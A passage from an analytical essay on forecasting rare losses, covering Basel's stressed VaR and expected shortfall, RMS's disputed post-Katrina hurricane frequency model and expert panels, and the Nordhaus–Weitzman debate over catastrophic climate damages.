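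Jorion thinks this slowness is a good feature in a capital rule, and it is partly deliberate, because regulators require banks to use at least a year of data. It is also a main reason why VaR failed as a forecast in both crises. A more accurate model would have raised capital requirements sharply in September 1998, when banks would have found it hardest to raise the money. If regulators want banks to survive a crisis without selling assets in a hurry, they have to make them hold the capital beforehand. For that they need a figure that stays high in calm markets, even though it is then a poor forecast of the next day's loss.

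### Stressed prices and expected shortfall

The changes after 2008 followed this logic. In 2009 the Basel Committee added a second capital charge, for which banks calculate the VaR of their current positions using prices from a year of severe financial stress. The prices of 2008 were new evidence about how far markets can fall, and an ordinary three-year window would have dropped them by 2012. The decision to keep using them permanently is a safety margin. Stressed VaR estimates the losses a bank would face if such a year returned, but not the probability that it will. In that respect it resembles Taleb's list of crises, though it covers only one crisis.

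Calibrating a model to a single crisis also has the weakness that Taleb warned of, because the next crisis may hit different assets. Danielsson and his co-authors write in their VoxEU column that such a model is unlikely to do well in another crisis. They add in their longer study that forecasts disagree most about the worst periods, so a rule that ties capital to those periods makes the disagreement affect capital in quiet years too.

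In 2013 the Committee proposed replacing the 99% VaR with a 97.5% expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. It adopted the change in 2016 and revised the standard in 2019. Each country has to write the standard into its own rules, and the European Union and Britain have both delayed their starting dates. Expected shortfall is harder for a bank to manipulate than VaR, because pushing a loss beyond the threshold no longer removes it from the figure.

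The new figure, the 97.5% expected shortfall, is barely higher than the old one, the 99% VaR. On a bell curve they are 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations. Danielsson and Zhou estimate how fat the tails of American share returns are, and at their average estimate the expected shortfall is about 9% above the VaR. That difference is much smaller than the error band on either figure. The change came from a decision to measure something more relevant, not from new data about losses.

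Expected shortfall is harder to measure well than the VaR it replaces. It depends on the size of the few largest losses in the sample, and with the same average tail its variance is about 40% higher. Regulators also find it harder to backtest, because they have to compare one average with another instead of counting violations. The models' estimates also differed more under the 2013 proposal (see the risk ratios in the table). Danielsson and colleagues attribute most of the increase to another part of the proposal, which had banks use overlapping ten-day periods, so that a single extreme day appeared in the data ten times.

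Expected shortfall also cannot reveal a loss that is absent from the data. The trader who sells insurance against a crash has a 99% VaR of zero even if the bank knows how often crashes happen, whereas expected shortfall would then capture his risk. But a bank that looks back over 250 days has a 78% chance of finding no crash, in which case it will estimate his expected shortfall at zero too. Recalculating his position with 2008 prices would reveal the risk only if he had insured customers against something that happened that year.

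## The hurricane model that was revised upward after Katrina

A bank can test its VaR against about 250 trading days a year, but an insurer of houses on the American coast can test its estimates against only one hurricane season a year. Major hurricanes, with sustained winds of at least 111 miles an hour, strike the United States about twice in three years on average. Insurers therefore rely on catastrophe models, programs that simulate thousands of possible storms and estimate what each would cost. After Hurricane Katrina devastated New Orleans in August 2005, Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a Californian firm whose model many insurers used, raised its estimate of the frequency of major hurricane landfalls by 43%. No major hurricane came ashore in the next eleven seasons, but ten did in the nine seasons after that.

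### How storm frequency affects the price of insurance

A catastrophe model combines four inputs: how often each kind of storm occurs, how hard its winds blow at each address, how badly such winds damage each type of building, and how much the insurer would have to pay. Suppose a storm that comes once in 50 years would do $30,000 of damage to a $300,000 house, and the policy has a $6,000 deductible. The insurer would pay $24,000, so this storm adds $24,000/50, or $480, to the average annual loss on the policy. The model repeats the calculation for every storm and every house and adds up the results.

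Because frequency multiplies everything else in the calculation, making every storm 40% more frequent raises the $480 to $672 and the average annual loss on every other policy by 40% too. A mistake about frequency therefore affects every policy on the coast, unlike a mistake about how well tiled roofs stand up to wind, which affects only houses with tiled roofs.

If storms become 40% more frequent, rare, very large losses usually rise by less than 40%. A loss that used to happen once in 140 years now happens once in 100, so an insurer that prepares for the 100-year loss needs enough money for the old 140-year loss. That takes 40% more money if doubling the size of a loss halves the chance of exceeding it, but only 18% more if doubling the size cuts the chance to a quarter.

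The other inputs are uncertain as well. Claims Journal's *Computer Models Reassess Fla. Hurricane Risk Following Busy 2004 Season* (2005) reports that the models then under review in Florida put the state's average annual storm losses between $1.8 billion and $3.6 billion. One model predicted that Hurricane Charley would cost the state-run insurer $799 million in a single county, but six months later the insurer had paid $154 million there. After Katrina, RMS and a competitor found widespread errors in the data that insurers had entered. Some insurers had coded floating casinos in Mississippi as concrete buildings on land. The change in frequency was therefore smaller than the existing disagreement between models, but it raised nearly everyone's modelled losses at once.

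### Four scientists in Bermuda

Standard models took their frequencies from more than a century of storm records, an approach modellers adopted after Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, according to Insurance & Technology. Paige St. John of the *Sarasota Herald-Tribune* investigated how RMS came to depart from it. *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010) describes a meeting in a Bermuda hotel room in October 2005, about six weeks after Katrina.

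RMS had invited four scientists: Jim Elsner of Florida State University, who studied hurricane statistics; Tom Knutson of the US government's ocean and weather agency; Mark Saunders, a British climate physicist; and Kerry Emanuel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had recently published a paper linking climate change to more destructive storms. RMS asked them how many hurricanes would form from 2006 to 2010, how many would reach land, how many would reach the Caribbean, and how long the trend would last. Their four estimates differed, but all were above the historical average. RMS took the mean, which raised its figure for major US landfalls from 0.63 a year to 0.90.

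St. John writes that hurricane scientists were divided over whether hurricane activity was increasing, and that all four on the panel thought it was. If so, their average was a poor guide to what hurricane scientists in general believed. Averaging also removed the differences between the four figures, which were the best available sign of the panel's uncertainty.

Elsner wanted to discuss a fifth question, where the storms would go, because his research suggested that activity would move north towards the Carolinas. He recalls the facilitator saying there was no time because people had planes to catch. "We were just winging it," he told St. John. RMS assigned most of the increase to Florida. The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper, reports that the *Tampa Tribune* also concluded that RMS had added its own regional projections to the experts' consensus.

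RMS then raised its modelled insurance losses for the Gulf coast, Florida and the Southeast by 40%, according to a *Houston Chronicle* report that Climateer Investing (2008) reposted. An increase of that size is what one would expect if storms became about 40% more frequent. RMS released the model in May 2006, but by that January at least half a dozen reinsurers, which insure insurers, were already using the new numbers to set their prices.

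In December 2005 A.M. Best, which rates the finances of insurers, adopted the five-year model for its stress test. An insurer would have to show that it could survive two 100-year hurricanes in a row. St. John reports that the industry would have needed another $82 billion to pass.

It is hard to know how much of the $82 billion came from the change in frequency, because the 2006 model also raised the estimated cost of each storm. In a second article from her Pulitzer-winning series, St. John explains that RMS had added costs for fraudulent claims and price-gouging by contractors and, in eight cities, for the economic collapse that might follow a very large storm. For some Florida businesses, these additions raised premiums more than the change in frequency did.

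Commercial pressure raised prices too. The average price of reinsurance in Florida doubled from $9.90 to $20 per $100 of cover, more than a 40% rise in expected losses can explain by itself. Several reinsurance executives told investors that they had held back cover to get a better price later.

### Was the long-run average out of date?

RMS argued that the Atlantic had changed. It had produced more storms since 1995 than from 1970 to 1994, so an average over the whole century would understate the current danger. According to Insurance Journal (2007), a representative of the firm said that models relying only on the long-term average give a static view of risk. The argument is reasonable, because insurers sell cover for the coming year, and the risk in 1920 is useful to them only if it resembles the present risk.

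The most persistent critic of the forecast was Roger Pielke Jr., a professor of environmental studies at the University of Colorado, but some of his figures support it. His paper *United States hurricane landfalls and damages* compares busy and quiet Atlantic seasons between 1966 and 2008. The United States averaged 2.1 hurricane landfalls of all strengths in seasons with at least 11 named storms, and 1.0 in the others. RMS forecast 2.1 landfalls a year for 2006 to 2010, which amounted to expecting five busy seasons in a row.

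The landfall record before the forecast supports it only weakly. Ten major hurricanes struck the United States in the eleven seasons from 1995 to 2005, or 0.91 a year, almost exactly the rate the panel predicted. But seven of them came in 2004 and 2005. From 1995 to 2003 the rate was one every three years, about half the long-run average, although the Atlantic was already in its busier phase. If landfalls are independent and the true rate is the long-run average of 0.63 a year, the chance of ten or more in eleven seasons is about 16%. The same record is only 1.8 times as probable at the panel's rate of 0.90 as at 0.63.

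Adding the seven landfalls of 2004 and 2005 to a century of records raises the long-run average by less than 10%. The rest of the 43% increase came from a judgement that the recent past was a better guide to the next five years than the whole record.

Pielke doubts that busier Atlantic seasons bring many more hurricanes to the American coast. Most of the increase in storm activity had occurred in the eastern Atlantic, far from land, and the number of named storms explains only about 21% of the variation in landfalls from year to year. To test the connection, he imagined a forecaster who knew how many storms would form each season from 2000 and multiplied that number by the average share that reach the coast as hurricanes. These forecasts would have been more accurate than the average of past landfalls in only five of nine years.

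Nzerem, Jewson and Laepple, who worked on RMS's forecasting methods, argued that landfalls might have changed even though no change could be detected. A lasting rise from 0.63 to 0.90 would take decades to show up clearly in the landfall record, yet it would raise an insurer's losses by about 40% in the meantime. Pielke therefore seems wrong to call the argument academic on the grounds that a change nobody can detect can hardly have much practical significance. But the researchers' argument gives no reason to choose 0.90, because a smaller rise or a fall could equally have gone undetected.

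### Objections from participants, a rival and Florida

By 2010 two of the four Bermuda scientists no longer supported the estimates. Elsner said he had expected a scholarly discussion and grew uncomfortable when he realised RMS wanted numbers to put into its program. Emanuel had come to question any five-year prediction of major hurricanes. Knutson said he would give the same assessment again, and Saunders did not respond to St. John's questions.

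Karen Clark, founder and then head of the competing firm AIR Worldwide, said that she had urged A.M. Best not to require a model "based on theories". She did not object to insurers having an alternative model, but thought it unwise to rush into an untested one that would change their figures dramatically. AIR and a third firm, EQECAT, soon produced their own five-year models, though AIR told its clients that it considered only the long-term version credible. Clark had a commercial interest in criticising RMS, but AIR reduced that interest somewhat by selling a similar product.

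Consumer groups thought the motive was money. In a letter to regulators, Robert Hunter of the Consumer Federation of America called RMS "a vehicle for collusive pricing", according to Claims Journal (2007). RMS replied that its figures came entirely from science, not from pressure by insurers. The published evidence of bias mainly concerns the firm's customers. When a later panel lowered the estimate, a reinsurance broker told St. John that underwriters who had been quick to adopt the model when its estimates rose "didn't commit to sticking with it through reductions". If customers adopt increases more readily than reductions, prices can rise on average even when the forecast is right on average.

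Insurers in Florida can use a catastrophe model to set rates only if a state commission has approved it. Claims Journal's *RMS Withdraws Five-Year Hurricane Model from Florida* (2007) reports that the reviewers questioned how RMS had chosen its scientists, what it had asked them, and why its calculations used years with a warm sea surface. They could not verify that RMS's method of collecting expert opinion was acceptable. According to St. John, RMS withdrew the model when it learned that the reviewers planned to reject it. Georgia also refused the model.

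Hemant Shah, who ran RMS, thought Florida was suppressing a credible view of risk to keep insurance affordable. The state had a reason to prefer low estimates, just as reinsurers had to prefer high ones. Florida's refusal had limited effect because the state did not regulate what reinsurers charged. State Farm added $1.5 billion to its estimate of potential hurricane losses to allow for more frequent storms, bought more reinsurance, and passed on the cost in a 47% rate increase.

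Unlike the reviewers of the reactor study, these critics had an alternative number. They could put 0.63 back in place of 0.90 and leave the rest of the program unchanged. This nearly met Fung's demand for an alternative that keeps the useful parts of the old model, but nobody could yet prove that 0.63 was better. The long-run average could also serve as a baseline. The essay *Catastrophe Models* had already suggested judging such models by whether they outperform a public benchmark that adjusts past losses for changes in society. By that standard, RMS had to show that its forecast improved on the historical record.

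### Thirty-nine models and a random-number generator

RMS repeated the exercise every year. In October 2008 it brought seven scientists, including Pielke, to Miami. This time Tony O'Hagan, a British statistician, asked them to judge 39 forecasting models instead of predicting storms themselves. He specialises in expert elicitation, the structured collection of probabilities or quantities from specialists. Each scientist received 30 plastic counters to help weigh the models against one another, and RMS combined the results.

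Christine Ziehmann of RMS told the *Houston Chronicle* that this method avoided the danger of picking a single model when scientists disagreed about which was best. The panel predicted about 0.8 major landfalls a year, or 20% above the long-run average, down from the 40% above average that the Bermuda panel had predicted.

Pielke then ranked the same 39 models with a random-number generator and got almost the same result as the panel. He concluded that the scientists' judgement had been no more useful to RMS than random choice.

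Random choices could do so well because their weighted average tends to fall close to the plain average of the models. Pielke's paper cites a set of 20 models by Jewson and colleagues whose forecasts ranged from 8% below the long-run average to 43% above it. Suppose the 39 models were spread evenly over the same range, so their plain average was 17.5% above. If seven people each place 30 counters at random, the weighted average will usually fall within two percentage points of that figure. Any panel whose members prefer different models, for whatever reasons, will also come out near the plain average. To reach 30%, the scientists would have had to agree on the models with the highest forecasts.

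Pielke's test therefore suggests that the panel's opinions hardly affected the forecast, but it cannot show that the forecast was wrong. According to Pielke (2009), O'Hagan replied on his own behalf, not for RMS. One possible defence of such a panel is that specialists who see no reason to prefer any model should weight them about equally, and that nobody could know they would do so without asking them. An average of many reasonable models may also be a good forecast.

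But the result then depends on who chose the models. Pielke considered the selection of 39 "biased upwards". RMS said the scientists could have chosen the long-term average instead, but Pielke said they "were strongly encouraged not to do so". Judith Curry, a climatologist on the panel, had no confidence in any of the models. She believed climate change was making Atlantic hurricanes stronger, so she had no obvious reason to resist a higher estimate. Yet when RMS announced that hurricane scientists now agreed much more about the effect of warmer seas, she told the *Houston Chronicle* that nobody could conclude this from such a diverse group.

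### Twenty seasons of landfalls

RMS's forecast implied 10 or 11 hurricane landfalls from 2006 to 2010, including four or five major ones. Only four hurricanes came ashore, none of them major. All four struck Texas or Louisiana, which matched neither RMS's emphasis on Florida nor Elsner's expectation of a shift towards the Carolinas. The Atlantic did stay active, as RMS had expected, with an average of nearly 14 named storms a year, but this did not produce the landfalls it had forecast. In 2010 there were 19 named storms, and none reached the United States as a hurricane.

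Robert Muir-Wood of RMS had defended the forecast after its first two seasons, in comments published in *RMS Response to Forecast Evaluation* (Pielke, 2007). He said that two quiet years could prove nothing. This is nearly true, since two seasons without a major landfall favour a rate of 0.63 a year over 0.90 by only 1.7 to one. He added that average losses over the past five years were still well above the historical average. But those years included 2004 and 2005, the seasons that had prompted the forecast, so they could not be used to test it. He also found it interesting that three successive panels had given almost the same answer. As with the banks' models before 2008, agreement between forecasts is weak evidence that they are accurate.

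After three seasons, Pielke calculated that RMS's forecast could beat the long-run average only if seven more hurricanes struck in 2009 and 2010, five of them major. His test was slightly too strict. That many would have brought the totals up to the forecast, but six, four of them major, would have put the totals closer to the forecast than to the average. By the end of 2009 he was judging the forecast by losses, and he wrote that it could still succeed if insured losses in 2010 reached $23 billion, which had about a 6% chance on the historical record. No hurricane came ashore in 2010. Pielke noted that RMS did not intend its forecast as a five-year total. The firm also issued a new forecast each year.

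The table extends the comparison to 2025, treating landfalls as independent. The 2026 season runs until the end of November.

| Seasons | Major US landfalls | Expected at 0.63 a year | Expected at 0.90 a year | Rate that the record favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 0 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 0.63, by 3.9 to 1 |
| 2011–2015 | 0 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 0.63, by 3.9 to 1 |
| 2016–2020 | 5 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 0.90, by 1.5 to 1 |
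| 2021–2025 | 5 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 0.90, by 1.5 to 1 |
| All 20 seasons | 10 | 12.6 | 18 | 0.63, by about 6 to 1 |

The later landfalls were Harvey and Irma in 2017, Michael in 2018, Laura and Zeta in 2020, Ida in 2021, Ian in 2022, Idalia in 2023, and Helene and Milton in 2024. Six of the ten struck Florida. RMS never claimed that 0.90 would hold until 2025, so only the first row tests its original forecast. The other rows test the assumption that the increase would last. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely in 2005 would have given the lower one about a 79% chance by the end of 2010, 95% by the end of 2016, and 86% by the end of 2025.

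Counting major landfalls also leaves out some costly storms. Ike in 2008 and Sandy in 2012 each caused tens of billions of dollars of damage, although neither had the winds of a major hurricane when it reached the American coast.

Five years could never have settled the dispute. By the method used earlier for annual disasters, adapted to a count of storms, the average gain in evidence each year if the true rate is 0.90 is

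0.90 × ln(0.90/0.63) − (0.90 − 0.63) ≈ 0.051.

If the true rate were 0.90 major landfalls a year, it would take about 59 years (ln 20 divided by 0.051) for the evidence to favour that rate over 0.63 by 20 to one on average. One would expect 53 major landfalls in that time, compared with 37 at the lower rate. This is consistent with Pielke's conclusion that nobody could demonstrate skill in such forecasts for many decades.

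The true wait may be longer, because landfalls seem to come in clusters. At a steady rate of 0.63 a year, the chance of seven or more major landfalls in any two given seasons is about 1 in 3,000, and the chance of none in any eleven given seasons is about 1 in 1,000. Both happened within 13 seasons. These figures exaggerate how strange the sequence was, because anyone who searches a long record for extremes will find some, but they still give some support to RMS's belief that the rate changes from one period to another. If it does, the rate may have fallen just as RMS raised its forecast.

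### The medium-term rate today

RMS cancelled its annual panel after the quiet season of 2009, and by the autumn of 2010 it had removed expert opinion from the method. Some years later, AIR criticised RMS's approach, and RMS replied that references to expert elicitation were about a decade out of date, according to InsuranceERM's *RMS responds to AIR's attack on hurricane risk modelling*. It said its medium-term rate combines forecasts from several models, which it scores against the entire historical record. Clients can also use the long-term average, or medium-term rates based on different assumptions.

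Scoring models against a century of storms is a better check than asking four people, but the modellers had already seen the data. Pielke found a correlation of 0.33 between the number of goals in English football's FA Cup final and the damage from the next hurricane season. This relationship would score well against the record but has no predictive value. He also compares hurricane forecasting to a swindle in which someone tells half of 65,536 people that one football team will win and the other half that it will lose. Each week, the swindler writes again only to those who received the right prediction, splitting them in the same way. After eight weeks, 256 people have seen eight correct predictions. Similarly, with enough hurricane models, some will fit the past by luck. A long record makes a lucky fit less likely, but only forecasts made in advance can rule it out.

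About 15 seasons have passed since the firm dropped its panels, far too few to show whether its medium-term rate predicts better than the long-run average. If the true rate were 20% above the average of 0.63, as the 2008 panel thought, it would take about 250 years, on average, for the evidence to favour the higher rate by 20 to one.

Pielke advises insurers to start from the historical record, treat any departure from it as a hedge, and state the reason. An insurer might reasonably hold more capital than the record requires, because going bankrupt after a hurricane costs its customers far more than holding too much capital in a quiet year. A.M. Best could have asked for the same $82 billion as a safety margin. Florida's homeowners might still have paid for it, but they could have argued about how much safety to buy without first agreeing on a forecast of Atlantic hurricanes up to 2010.

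## Catastrophic damage in economic models of climate change

Insurers can check a hurricane forecast against later landfalls, but no modern economy has experienced 6°C of warming, so economists have to estimate the damage by extending a curve fitted to much smaller changes. The best-known model that does this is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, developed by William Nordhaus of Yale. Its most prominent critic, Martin Weitzman of Harvard, argued in 2009 that, on assumptions most economists accept, the expected loss has no upper limit.

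### From a tonne of carbon dioxide to lost output

DICE treats the world as a single economy. Production releases carbon dioxide unless people pay to cut emissions, and the gas builds up in the atmosphere. The model calculates the resulting warming using the climate sensitivity, which is the eventual rise in temperature when the concentration of carbon dioxide doubles. A damage curve then converts the warming into a percentage of world output lost each year. The model calculates the path of emission cuts that gives the highest total welfare after discounting, which gives future losses less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 6% a year, a loss of $1 million in 150 years counts for about $120 today.

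The value of cutting one tonne of emissions, known as the social cost of carbon, depends on the slope of the damage curve. Suppose the world produces $100 trillion a year and has already warmed by 2.5°C. Another billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would warm it by about 0.00045°C. On the curve Nordhaus used in 2008, each extra degree at that point costs about 1.2% of output, so the billion tonnes would cost about $520 million a year, or 52 cents a tonne. If that loss continues forever and the discount rate is 2% a year, each tonne does $26 of damage.

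The curve comes from a small collection of studies. In *A Survey of Global Impacts of Climate Change*, Nordhaus and Moffat (2017) tried to replicate an earlier compilation, found many errors in it, and ended up with 36 usable estimates from 27 studies. They fitted a quadratic curve, in which damage rises with the square of the warming, and added 25% for harms that the studies leave out. They estimated a loss of 2.04% of income at 3°C, give or take 2.21 percentage points, and 8.06% at 6°C, give or take 2.43 points.

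Few of these studies cover high temperatures. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) called the research on impacts extremely crude and said it mostly covered rich countries and warming of up to 2.5°C. The economist Steve Keen is much harsher in *The appallingly bad neoclassical economics of climate change* (2020). He objects that some economists assumed that about 90% of output is safe because it is produced indoors, and that others used the present relationship between temperature and income to estimate the effects of future warming.

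Weitzman made a milder version of the second objection. He argued that economists can't predict how people would fare if the whole planet warmed by 12°C, with very different changes in each region, just because people live well in places 12°C warmer than Yakutsk in Siberia. He thought such comparisons were probably the best method available for small changes, and was uneasy only about extending them to large ones.

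### Two curves through the same evidence

Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, tested how much the extension matters. If *T* is the warming in degrees, the DICE curve of 2008 leaves this fraction of output:

1 / (1 + (*T*/20.46)²).

Weitzman kept that formula and added one term:

1 / (1 + (*T*/20.46)² + (*T*/6.081)^6.754).

The new term is tiny when warming is well below 6°C and very large when warming is well above it. The table gives the losses from both formulas.

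| Warming | Loss on the DICE curve | Loss on Weitzman's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 0.53% | 0.54% |
| 2.5°C | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 4°C | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 6°C | 7.9% | 50% |
| 12°C | 26% | 99% |

At 1.5°C the curves differ by less than a hundredth of a percent of output, which is too little for economists to detect. Even at 3°C, both losses lie well inside Nordhaus and Moffat's error band. Weitzman chose losses of 50% at 6°C and 99% at 12°C because they seemed plausible to him, then picked the two constants to match. He didn't estimate those losses from data either. He wrote that all damage functions are made up, especially for extreme situations, and invited readers to substitute their own guesses.

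Two damage curves can differ in slope even where their total losses are close. At 2.5°C Weitzman's curve is about one and a half times as steep as the other, which raises the $26 social cost of carbon in the example to about $40. At 4°C his curve is more than five times as steep.

Nordhaus has some evidence for choosing a quadratic. He told The Week, for *The deadly hidden risks within the most prominent economic model*, that it fits the available estimates better than a straight line or a higher power. Nordhaus and Moffat also looked for a threshold or a sharp upward bend and found neither, but a bend beginning at 4°C would hardly show in studies of 2.5°C. Their error band is almost as narrow at 6°C as at 3°C and would exclude Weitzman's 50%. However, if the quadratic is the wrong kind of curve, the band can't be trusted that far from most of the evidence.

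The choice of damage curve greatly changes the estimated loss at greenhouse gas concentrations that were considered acceptable in many modelling studies. Under the gradual policy recommended in some of them, concentrations would approach the equivalent of 750 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide, compared with 280 before industrialisation. With one of Weitzman's temperature distributions, the median warming at 750 ppm is 4.3°C, with a 19% chance of 6°C or more. A rough calculation using that same distribution for both curves gives an average loss of about 5% of output on the DICE curve and 25% on Weitzman's.

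### The dismal theorem

Uncertainty about temperature is a second problem. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, gave 3°C as its best estimate of climate sensitivity but could not exclude values substantially above 4.5°C. Weitzman's 2012 paper compares three distributions that all give a 50% chance of more than 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C. The chance of more than 10°C is 1.4% under the power law, 0.1% under the lognormal and less than one in a million under the normal distribution.

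Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, started from 22 published studies of climate sensitivity, which on average gave a 5% chance of a value above 7°C. He then allowed for the carbon that warming would release from soils and permafrost. The standard formula for sensitivity is 1.2/(1 − *g*), where *g* measures how strongly feedbacks amplify warming. He assumed the extra releases would add 0.067 to *g*, which raises a sensitivity of 3°C to only 3.6°C, but one of 7°C to 11.5°C. He settled on a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called these figures "wildly uncertain".

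His theorem explains why such uncertainty might matter without limit. It has four steps.

1. Future consumption, after subtracting climate damage, is uncertain. Its logarithm, *y*, has a spread that nobody knows exactly. This unknown spread plays the part of climate sensitivity, because it magnifies the shock.
2. Economists learn about the spread from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the values it might still have turns even a bell curve into a Student *t* distribution, whose tail follows a power law. This is the effect of doubt about spread described at the start, carried to its limit.
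3. An extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. In the standard formula, its value is proportional to consumption raised to the power −*η*, where *η* measures aversion to risk. If *η* is 2 and consumption falls to a tenth, an extra dollar becomes 100 times as valuable. The formula has no ceiling as consumption approaches zero.
4. The expected value of one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption is therefore proportional to

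∫ e^(−*ηy*) *f*(*y*) d*y*,

where *f*(*y*) is the probability density. As *y* becomes very negative, the first factor grows exponentially while the second shrinks only as a power. The exponential eventually wins, so the integral is infinite.

In this model, people would give up any amount today to secure one certain unit in the future. The result stays infinite with any finite amount of data, though with more data the infinity comes from more extreme losses. Suppose the density falls as the 100th power of the logarithmic loss, and *η* is 2. In the far tail, the product inside the integral keeps shrinking until consumption has fallen to about e⁻⁵⁰ of its present level. For a world that consumes $100 trillion a year, that is about two millionths of a cent a year. It is hard to see why the possibility of consumption below that level should affect climate policy.

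Weitzman, who did not take the infinity literally, made the expected value finite by putting a floor under consumption, representing the death of civilisation. He linked the floor to how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of dying. If *η* is 2 and the value of a life is 100 times annual consumption, the floor is about 1% of present consumption. If the value is 1,000 times, as he thought possible for a whole civilisation, the floor is 0.1%. An extra dollar is worth about 10,000 times as much as today at the first floor and a million times as much at the second, and no market or experiment shows which floor is right.

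### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus agreed in his first response, *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), that the choice of distribution matters, but held that the theorem applies only under limited conditions. He explained in a 2010 draft that the theorem requires both a fat enough tail and a value of extra consumption that rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

He illustrated the second condition with an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. If the loss from extinction is infinite, society should pay even if the chance of a collision is 10⁻²⁰, or even one in a number with a million zeros. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive. This is a convincing objection to treating the loss as infinite, though DICE uses the same family of utility functions. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) replied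 that if the function gives absurd results near zero consumption, that is another reason to doubt how DICE values catastrophes.

Nordhaus tested the first condition with economic history. He collected 6,543 overlapping ten-year periods from data on 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of them and by more than half in about 1%. He fitted a power law to the declines, with an exponent of 4.2 for all disasters and 2.4 for the very worst. In his simplified model, the expected value of an extra dollar is infinite only if risk aversion exceeds the exponent by more than one. He concluded that an infinite value would require more risk aversion than economists normally observe.

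This calculation seems to contain a slip. Nordhaus measured the exponent of the cumulative distribution, but his condition uses the exponent of the density, which is one lower. With a consistent definition, the threshold for risk aversion equals the measured exponent, which is 2.4 for the worst disasters. Weitzman used a risk aversion of 2 in his 2009 example and 3 in his 2012 one. The history therefore doesn't rule out the dismal result as clearly as Nordhaus thought, although it can't establish it either. The declines Nordhaus used were also in single countries, which could trade with a world that had not collapsed.

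For his third argument, Nordhaus used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to estimate an upper bound on climate sensitivity. Warming also releases carbon dioxide, so a simple comparison of the temperature and carbon dioxide records overstates how much the gas warms the planet. The result, nearly 11°C per doubling of carbon dioxide, can therefore serve as a ceiling. He proposed cutting off the distribution at about 12°C, which removes the infinity. He also objected to Weitzman's averaging of the 22 studies. If the studies are independent, combining them should narrow the uncertainty, but averaging their upper limits does not. Weitzman answered that most climate scientists regard them as different models, not repeated measurements from one model.

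Nordhaus's most useful point is that the theorem contains no policy, and an infinite expected loss gives no reason to act if no action changes it. Weitzman's 2012 paper partly fills this gap by comparing greenhouse gas concentrations. Stabilising at 550 ppm instead of 750 cuts the chance of at least 6°C of warming from 19% to 3% on the lognormal curve. Waiting to change course until the outlook worsens, as critics could still suggest, would leave much of the warming in place. By Weitzman's figures, about 35% of each tonne of carbon dioxide remains in the air after a century and 20% after a thousand years.

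### What capping the loss does

The 2012 paper also shows how large a finite answer can be. Weitzman asked what share of consumption, now and forever, people would give up to avoid the consequences of 750 ppm. He capped warming at 18°C and used the lognormal distribution, his own damage curve, a risk aversion of 3 and a discount rate of 6%, which gave an answer of 42%. He then changed one assumption at a time, except in the last row, where he changed two.

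| Assumption changed | Share of consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| DICE damage curve | about 0% |
| Thin-tailed normal distribution | 19% |
| Power-law distribution | 73% |
| Cap at 12°C | 9% |
| Cap at 24°C | 62% |
| Risk aversion of 2, and impatience of 1.5% a year | about 1% |

The last row uses values close to Nordhaus's. They give nearly the same discount rate as Weitzman's values, so the two sets would lead to almost identical policies in a model without uncertainty. But Weitzman's values give much more weight to a small chance of a catastrophe 150 years away.

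In Weitzman's formula, more than nine-tenths of the 42% comes from warming above 12°C, which has a 0.4% chance. About a third comes from the chance of reaching the 18°C cap, roughly one in 9,000. Weitzman says that warming of 12°C would probably take millennia, but his simple model assumes the whole loss arrives at once in 150 years. Moving the arrival to 200 years lowers the 42% to 11%.

In 2021 the IPCC put the 90% range for climate sensitivity at 2 to 5°C. Refitting the lognormal curve to give a 5% chance of exceeding 5°C, and changing nothing else, reduces the estimate from 42% to about 5%. New evidence can therefore greatly lower a catastrophic estimate, but a power law through the same two points still gives more than 40%. Neither calculation includes the slow release of carbon from permafrost. Weitzman described the lack of robustness as his main robust finding, and the newer evidence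 hasn't changed that.

### Pindyck's objection and the modellers' defence

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went further than Weitzman. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), he answered his own question with "very little". He argued that a modeller can obtain almost any social cost of carbon by choosing the discount rate and the damage curve, and that the models provide no information about the chance of a catastrophe, which matters most. He particularly objected that an elaborate computer model makes these choices look like scientific knowledge. He returned to the subject in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2017).

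Pindyck proposed instead to ask specialists directly for rough probabilities of very large losses, and to present the answers openly as opinion. He later surveyed experts on how likely climate change was to reduce world output by various amounts, including 20% or more, and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent the extreme outcomes. Dividing the value of the avoided loss by the tonnes cut gives an average cost per tonne of emissions. For example, if avoiding a set of catastrophes is worth $50 trillion today and requires a cut of 500 billion tonnes, the average cost is $100 per tonne. The experts' answers varied widely, but on average they implied a higher cost than the US government's model-based figures.

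This meets the demand for an alternative number, and it is clearly not a measurement. But the respondents have never seen a 20% loss from climate change either, and many have probably read the same damage studies. Nobody can check their answers for decades, and expert forecasts of global catastrophe have the same problem. A separate survey of 738 economists, *Gauging economic consensus on climate change*, found that they had become more alarmed over five years. Better evidence, greater worry or both could explain the change, and the average opinion doesn't show which.

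The modellers' best defence is that anyone can see their assumptions and replace them. Dietz and Stern (2014) did so with DICE in *Endogenous growth, convexity of damages and climate risk*. They let climate change harm the sources of economic growth, made the damage curve bend upwards more sharply and allowed for a high climate sensitivity. With these changes, the emissions cuts justified by the model went from modest to deep. Weitzman reports that Christopher Costello reran a model in which people should pay very little to avoid climate change. With Weitzman's damage and utility functions, the amount rose to about 95% of consumption.

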